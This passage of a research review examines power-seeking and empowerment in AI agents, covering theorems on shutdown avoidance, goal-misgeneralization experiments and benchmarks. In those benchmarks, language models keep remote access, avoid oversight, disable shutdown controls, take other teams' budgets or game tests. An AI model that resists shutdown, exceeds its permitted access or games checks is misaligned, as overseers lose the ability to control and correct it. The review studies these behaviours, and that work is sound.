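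Other proposals measure human power as the ability to attain many goals, which is closer to POWER than to mutual information. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines such a measure that accounts for what people know about the AI's behaviour and what they expect of others. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines individual measures across people and over time. It acknowledges that an AI system maximising the combined measure might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others, or sometimes refuse to be paused.

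Helping one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a bystander into gridworlds where an assistant moves boxes to raise a user's empowerment. In 27 to 96 per cent of the generated worlds, depending on the set-up, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Yang and colleagues prove that this must happen if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough to outweigh any gains elsewhere. They also found that more capable assistants did not always do more harm. They argue that relative reachability and AUP can miss the harm, because a state may remain reachable even when the bystander's actions no longer determine whether it is reached.

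### Measuring language-model agents

The same difference between two critics can measure an agent's influence over its own future. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies this measure to agents that read and write text. It uses a language model to turn observations and actions into vectors, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar vectors. In two text games where true empowerment could be calculated, its rank correlation with the estimates was 0.80 to 0.94. In a text gridworld, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut an agent's empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

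They then tested four models on websites built for research. Empowerment tracked average reward closely in three of the four areas, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The exception was an online shop, where success depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. The correlation pooled over all four areas was only 0.39.

In a separate test of power in a more familiar sense, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in as the shop's administrator. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones, although the estimator was given no definition of a login. Most of the gain came with the password, and the difference for usernames alone was not statistically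 significant. Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in estimated empowerment to monitor agents that gain access to restricted systems.

High estimates did not always mean real control. One model performed badly on a forum task but scored well on empowerment, because in 40 per cent of its attempts it went to the real internet. On a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and received varied error messages, which the estimator counted as influence. A monitor based on empowerment would raise false alarms about such agents.

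### Shared errors and loopholes

A bonus, a penalty and an aid to others can all use the same reachability estimate, so one mistake in it can distort all three. Suppose a critic has not learned that the door to D is one-way, as can happen when its training goals come only from later states on the same path. D then looks like any other room. A skill-based exploration bonus would give D 1.65 bits instead of 0, and the penalty for going there from H would be 0.094 instead of 0.76. An assistant using the same estimate would estimate little harm from a human walking through the door.

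Penalties are also sensitive to random errors. AUP takes the absolute value of each difference before adding them up, so errors do not cancel as they would in a plain average over goals. If the two values it compares have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, an action with no real effect receives an average penalty of 0.11, more than the true penalty for going from A to H. The contrastive estimators have a different weakness. Song and colleagues train their critics in only one direction, which can leave behind terms that depend on the state and action, like the term c(s, a) that Eysenbach and co-authors had to penalise. The estimate is right only if those terms cancel on average. True empowerment cannot be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative figure for invalid logins to this approximation.

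How an agent uses a good reachability estimate depends on whether the estimate serves as a bonus or a penalty, and on whose options it measures. A bonus for the agent's own empowerment gives it a reason to resist shutdown, whereas the AUP penalty, with a suitable baseline, gives it a reason to allow it. An agent that maximises human power has a reason to resist or allow shutdown depending on whether people have more options with it running. Myers and colleagues warn that reversing one sign would turn their assistant into a tool for handicapping political opponents. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-task method of Krakovna and co-authors protect the agent's own options. An agent could obey either and still take options away from people, as long as its own prospects stayed the same.

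An agent can also exploit the comparison with the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if doing nothing is the baseline, a self-driving car on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, since doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would have to define the equivalent for every task.

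The choice of auxiliary goals leaves another loophole. If the only auxiliary goals are to own a hammer and to own a saw, as in the earlier example, an agent that can already afford either tool could earn enough to buy both without being penalized.

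## Does goal-conditioned training leave a default drive for power?

When a designer rewards an agent for having options, it is no mystery that the agent prefers H. It would be more surprising in an agent whose designer rewarded it only for reaching goals. Training could leave that agent with a default drive for power if four things were all true:

1. The critic learns a goal-agnostic component that ranks states roughly as power does.
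2. The component takes a form that the rest of the network can easily use.
3. It influences the agent's actions separately from the value of the current goal.
4. The influence persists when the current goal gives no reason for it.

The evidence gets weaker down the list. The first factor that Schaul and colleagues found looks like such a component, although a critic that learns from recorded walks can rank the dead end above the hub. A dot-product critic makes the component easy to compute, but nobody seems to have checked whether a policy network uses it. The evidence that the component influences actions consists of calculations, such as the one in which a critic with a blank goal sends an agent from A to H. There is no direct evidence of persistence in goal-conditioned agents, and the nearest evidence comes from agents with a single task.

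### Power as a means or as an end

An agent that goes to H when its goal is A, with no later goal to prepare for, treats H as an end. Tarsney's theorems and the arguments that Thorstad and Gallow criticise are about power as a means.

Turner argued for the other possibility in a 2024 essay, shared on the Alignment Forum under the name TurnTrout. He expects people to train AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own. Because many tasks involve seeking power, training will repeatedly reinforce whatever inside the systems produced the power-seeking actions. Turner sees a "decent chance" that the reinforced parts of the network put power first for the AI's own sake. For example, one agent might buy computing time to finish its task, while another buys it because it likes having computing time. Both finish the task, so training reinforces both.

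This argument goes directly from reinforced actions to a motive without involving a critic, so it could be right even if the critic's goal-agnostic component is useless. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a different route, in which power remains a means to other goals. A system with misaligned goals behaves well while it expects supervisors to penalise misbehaviour, and the high reward it receives for this reinforces those goals.

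In a reply to Turner's post, the commenter gwern argued that an intrinsic drive of this kind is no different from an ordinary instrumental one. An agent that faces a wide variety of tasks should buy a little spare computing time as insurance, even if it cannot say what the time is for. Every agent must also stop deliberating at some point and act. A muscle contracts on a signal, without any reasoning about why, and its movements still serve the person's ends.

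This is a good reply for an agent that will get more tasks. But the two motives predict different behaviour when no more tasks are coming, or when preparing for them loses more value than it is expected to gain. In the five-state world at γ = 0.9, the average first-arrival value is 0.054 higher in H than in A. An agent that expects a random new goal after its next move, with probability q, should therefore give up at most 0.054q in value to wait in H instead of A. An agent that gives up more than this, or gives up anything when q is zero, has some motive besides preparing for new goals, unless it has misjudged q. A test would have to rule out that error.

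### Defaults that training cannot detect

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask which goals an agent could have learned, given how it behaved in training. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which that behaviour is optimal. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the behaviour of an agent trained there.

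They then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent cannot get back from there to any state it saw in training. The proof resembles the one for POWER:

1. Suppose some compatible goal makes shutdown optimal. Shutdown pays its reward once, while a place where the agent can stay pays again and again. So the reward for shutdown must be higher than the reward for any such place.
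2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these places. The agent now does better by going there and staying.
3. The swap affects only states outside the training data, so the new goal is just as compatible with training.
4. If there are n such places, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour carrying on, and no two goals share a partner.

If training picks a goal from the compatible set at random, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), ignoring ties. Here n is the number of places where the agent's discounted time can exceed one step. At γ = 0.9 that includes anywhere the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay, and at γ = 0.99 anywhere within 459 steps. Suppose an agent trained elsewhere arrives in H for the first time, and the door to D now ends the episode. The agent has four places to stay (H and the three rooms), so at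 least four-fifths of the compatible goals keep it out of D.

The agent still seeks power as a means here, because it avoids shutdown to collect the reward for something else. The theorem also applies less well to an agent that has practised goals throughout its environment, since the theorem requires a whole region that training never touched. Krakovna and Kramar would like others to relax some of their assumptions, including that the goal is chosen at random and that the agent learns a goal at all.

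However, the compatible set can contain default drives. Take the five-state world under the occupancy convention at γ = 0.9. Suppose the agent has learned to value each step at its goal at 1, as intended, but has also learned to value each step in H at b, whatever the goal. With goal B, an agent in H collects b + 9 by leaving for B and 10b by staying, so it leaves as long as b is below 1. No other pair of start and goal requires a smaller b. An agent with b = 0.9 would therefore behave perfectly on all 25 pairs, but if its goal input ever contributed no reward, it would go to H and stay.

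The same calculation counts against the hypothesis. A bonus for D can also be as large as 1 without causing the agent to fail any training test, and a bonus for a single room can be as large as 0.9. Correct behaviour in training is therefore as compatible with a default drive towards the dead end as with one towards H. Something else, such as the critic's goal-agnostic component, would have to favour H.

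The limit is much lower if the episode ends on arrival. Reaching B from H is then worth 0.9 once, and a bonus above 0.1 per step in H is enough to keep the agent there forever. Training would expose a bonus that large, because the agent would stop reaching its goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves a general version of this in a world of three states. One state is a means, which gives a reward of −1 per visit and leads to an end with a large reward M. After collecting M, the agent spends a long time in a third state before it can try again. Suppose M is 100 and a faulty reward function gives 5 for the means instead of −1. Under the faulty function, an agent that stays at the means gets 5 per step, while one that follows the intended route gets 105 per cycle, which is worse if the cycle lasts more than 21 steps. With a cycle that long,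 the agent stays at the means, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

They prove that the agent behaves this way however slightly the reward function leans towards the value function, provided M is large enough and the wait long enough. They attribute such a lean to a mistake in the standard way of learning rewards from people's choices, which treats each choice as a report of immediate reward when it also reflects what the person expects to happen later. If the data compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward is the value function itself, apart from a constant. Goal-conditioned training doesn't learn rewards from people, so this mistake cannot produce the drive there. But the proof does suggest that even a small weight on means could matter where an agent can stay at a means but visit its goals only occasionally.

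### Retargetable agents and an ideal one

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that agents act optimally. They ask whether someone can change what an agent does by changing a setting, such as its reward function. Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. For every ranking that puts the ghost first, swapping the ghost with either fruit gives a ranking under which Pac-Man survives, so at least twice as many rankings favour survival. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent decides, so it covers agents that learn by trial and error, and even a rule that has six numbered settings and goes to the ghost only on setting 1. It fails for a rule that picks the ghost whatever the setting.

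A capable goal-conditioned agent is retargetable by design, since changing its goal input changes where it goes. From H, it enters D for one of the five goals and stays out for the other four. But this is a tendency across goals, so retargetability alone gives no reason to expect a drive that persists whatever the current goal is.

It also matters whether the settings reward actions or final outcomes. At the start of the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If the settings reward particular actions, most settings will lead the agent to choose a fatal one. If they reward final outcomes, most settings will lead it to climb down, because most outcomes require it to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli expect that as training methods improve, it will become easier to retarget agents toward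 different outcomes. DQN never learned to leave the game's first room, so rewarding it for items in other rooms could not get it to go there. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently capable training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power, but they say their results don't prove that anyone will build unaligned agents that do.

Hayashi and Takahashi claim more. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment and plans over all possible futures, which no real computer could do. A more practical version, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through every plan. To its objective they add a penalty, with weight λ, for the difference between the agent's prediction of its own behaviour and the optimal policy. They then show that

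variational empowerment = mutual information − this difference

where the mutual information is between the agent's actions and its future. As the agent learns, the difference shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that such an agent seeks power for intrinsic reasons too, because it is driven to keep its options open. Given two regions with the same short-term reward, they say, it would prefer the one where it has more control.

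The equation doesn't support that conclusion. Reducing the difference raises variational empowerment to the true empowerment of the agent's situation, but doesn't move the agent to a situation with more empowerment. In D, an agent that predicts itself perfectly has reduced the difference to zero, but its empowerment is still zero. The penalty is also optional, since setting λ = 0 recovers the original Self-AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi rely on a proof that the agent's performance converges to AIXI's, so any extra drive would eventually have to stop reducing its reward. Their paper contains no experiments.

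### Why the drive may not form

A policy that is greedy with respect to an accurate critic has no separate preference for H. Training a policy without showing it the goal rewards search or imitation, unless the goal is revealed later. Even if a component did control behaviour, it would depend on the training goals, which may favour a dead end.

Turner's argument from reinforced actions runs into a problem in the five-state world. Going to H is the right move from a room for four of the five goals, but staying in H is right for only one, so training reinforces passing through H far more than staying there. Unlike H, money and computing time are things an agent can keep while it pursues something else, so the five-state world probably understates Turner's case.

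Training also corrects a default drive where it leads to mistakes. Under the occupancy convention, an agent in A with goal A loses 1 reward for each step it spends in H, so training would reduce a strong drive towards H. If the episode instead ends on arrival, the agent is never trained on what to do at its goal. Its behaviour there would depend on how the network generalises, so agents of this type are good candidates for finding a default drive.

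### The closest experiments

No published experiment seems to have trained agents on many goals and then tested whether they prefer powerful states when the goal is neutral. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) probably comes closest, though it used single-task agents. In one of its maze games, Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it already had.

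This agent was pursuing a means after it had stopped being useful, which is what the fourth step of the hypothesis requires. But keys regularly came before reward, and the experiment did not compare them with an equally familiar object that gave the agent no new options. Langosco and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that rewards for keys come more often than rewards for chests and so are easier to learn from. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same game and explicitly defines the mistaken goal as one that rewards keys as well as chests. On most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the intended and mistaken goals lead to nearly the same behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent with the mistaken goal takes long detours, so a test for a default drive needs levels of this type.

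Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic and policy of a CoinRun agent, and their results suggest that the two can learn different things. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and whether the coin was there made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. Predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic's values would have given the wrong answer. The same could happen with a goal-agnostic component, so finding one in a critic is weak evidence of how the agent acts.

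*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives stronger evidence that preferences can outlast their usefulness. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in random mazes, then trained most of them for another three million steps on a second target. They then put two objects at a time in a maze, using 276 pairs, and recorded which one each agent reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more popular of the two in about 90 per cent of unseen pairs. Agents continued to value features of the first target after the second stage, even when the new target didn't share them. When the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new target's other features.

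These preferences also depended on how noticeable a feature was. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross had the strongest effect of any shape. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So an agent might go to a hub because hubs look distinctive, a preference nobody could have predicted from the task. The results also count against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random, because training history and appearance together made some goals much likelier than others. But the targets in these mazes gave reward directly, which a hub usually doesn't do.

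### Language-model agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested something like a useless hub with a language model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had only one task, to reach a goal square in a small grid that it saw as text. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

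The key had no practical use for the model, so this is a preference of some sort. But the two-thirds figure has no baseline, since the researchers don't report how often the model took the same route in the identical grid without a key. They suggest that text about games associates keys with progress. In that case, the preference would come from familiarity with human writing, not from the agent's own experience of many tasks. The model may also have learned the association because keys are useful for so many things, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

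Two benchmarks from 2026 test for power-seeking in more realistic work. In one of them, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a language model runs a Linux computer and works through ten tasks in a row. The researchers count it as power-seeking if the model acquires resources, avoids oversight or resists termination beyond what the task needs, for example by configuring remote login and adding its own key so that it can always get back in. They tested seven models on 2,800 tasks under four conditions, some of which threatened the model with termination if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests. Other models judged the logs and tended to flag too much, so the researchers corrected the totals using cases that people had labelled. The corrected rate was between 0 and about 5 per cent for each model. When the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, the judges detected it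 every time.

A low rate of power-seeking is evidence against a strong default drive for power in these models, though the design could not distinguish such a drive from planning ahead. Extra power is useful but not necessary for the tasks, and each model can see the names of all later tasks. A model that keeps its access may be preparing for the next task, which gwern would say it should do. The judges also had to decide what each task needed, and Azarm and colleagues admit that this is often ambiguous. Gaming the tests and resisting changes to the goal were more common problems than power-seeking.

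*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides a more useful comparison. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the control that will shut down a machine. Eight versions of each task vary one thing at a time. In one, the shortcut is allowed and useful, and in another it is allowed but useless. A model that uses the shortcut only when it helps is treating it as a means, while a model that uses it even when it is useless has some other reason, such as habit or a drive. Simple checks on the state of the computer record whether the model used the shortcut, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the model's motives.

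Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 per cent. Blocking the official procedure had the biggest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points (33 of 210 runs). Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models seem to have taken the shortcut as a means to finish the task, because they mostly broke the rules when they could not finish otherwise. A general preference for resources or survival should have appeared more evenly across tasks and models.

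Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also report that earlier studies of shutdown resistance found high rates of sabotage, but that a follow-up traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording. All these models learned from human text before any training on tasks, so a preference for power could come from that text. The studies cannot show whether training on many goals adds to that preference.

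### A test that would decide

A direct test needs two places that differ in how much an agent can do from them but are equally familiar. Suppose a fork leads through two one-way doors. Behind one is a lobby with eight rooms and behind the other a lobby with two, and each goal is one of the ten rooms. At γ = 0.9, if all rooms are equally likely goals, the average first-arrival value is 0.72 from the large wing's lobby and 0.18 from the small wing's. The experiment would go as follows:

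1. Start equally many training episodes, of equal length, in each lobby, so that the agents see both equally often. Never make a lobby the goal. Vary the colours of the two wings from network to network, so that neither wing always looks more striking.
2. Train some networks with uniform goals and others with 75 per cent of the goals in the small wing. In the second group, the average values are 0.225 for the large wing's lobby and 0.675 for the small wing's, although the large wing still has more rooms.
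3. Include a light that shows whether another goal will follow the current one, and train every network to use it.
4. Test each network at the fork with a neutral goal, such as a familiar object with one copy in each wing at the same distance. Then test it with a blank goal.

The possible explanations predict different choices in the neutral task:

| Explanation | Uniform goals, none to follow | Uniform goals, another to follow | Mostly small-wing goals, none to follow |
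|---|---|---|---|
| Power as a means to the next goal | No preference | Large wing | No preference |
| Default drive learned from average values | Large wing | Large wing | Small wing |
| Liking for many options as such | Large wing | Large wing | Large wing |
| Familiarity | No preference | No preference | No preference |

The researchers should first check that the network interprets the light correctly on ordinary tasks, because a network that misreads it would look as though it had a drive for power. They could also penalize the agent for entering the large wing. A correct agent accepts a penalty of up to 0.54 to be in the large lobby instead of the small one when another uniformly drawn goal is certain to follow, and accepts no penalty when none will follow.

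To find out which step of the hypothesis fails, researchers would average the critic's estimates over goals in each lobby and compare them with the exact values. They would then try to decode the average from the policy's features and remove it, to see whether the preference disappears. The number of networks matters more than the number of episodes, because one network's choices all reflect the same training. Reliably distinguishing a 60 per cent preference from an even split would take about 200 networks, each counted once, which is roughly twice as many as Brown and Young trained for their main analysis.

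Researchers cannot control what a language model learned from its original training text, but they can train copies of the same model on different tasks and compare them. One copy would train on many tasks in which administrator access often becomes useful later, and another on tasks in which it never does, with access equally common in both. Each copy would then finish a task, learn that the session is about to end, and choose whether to give up its access.
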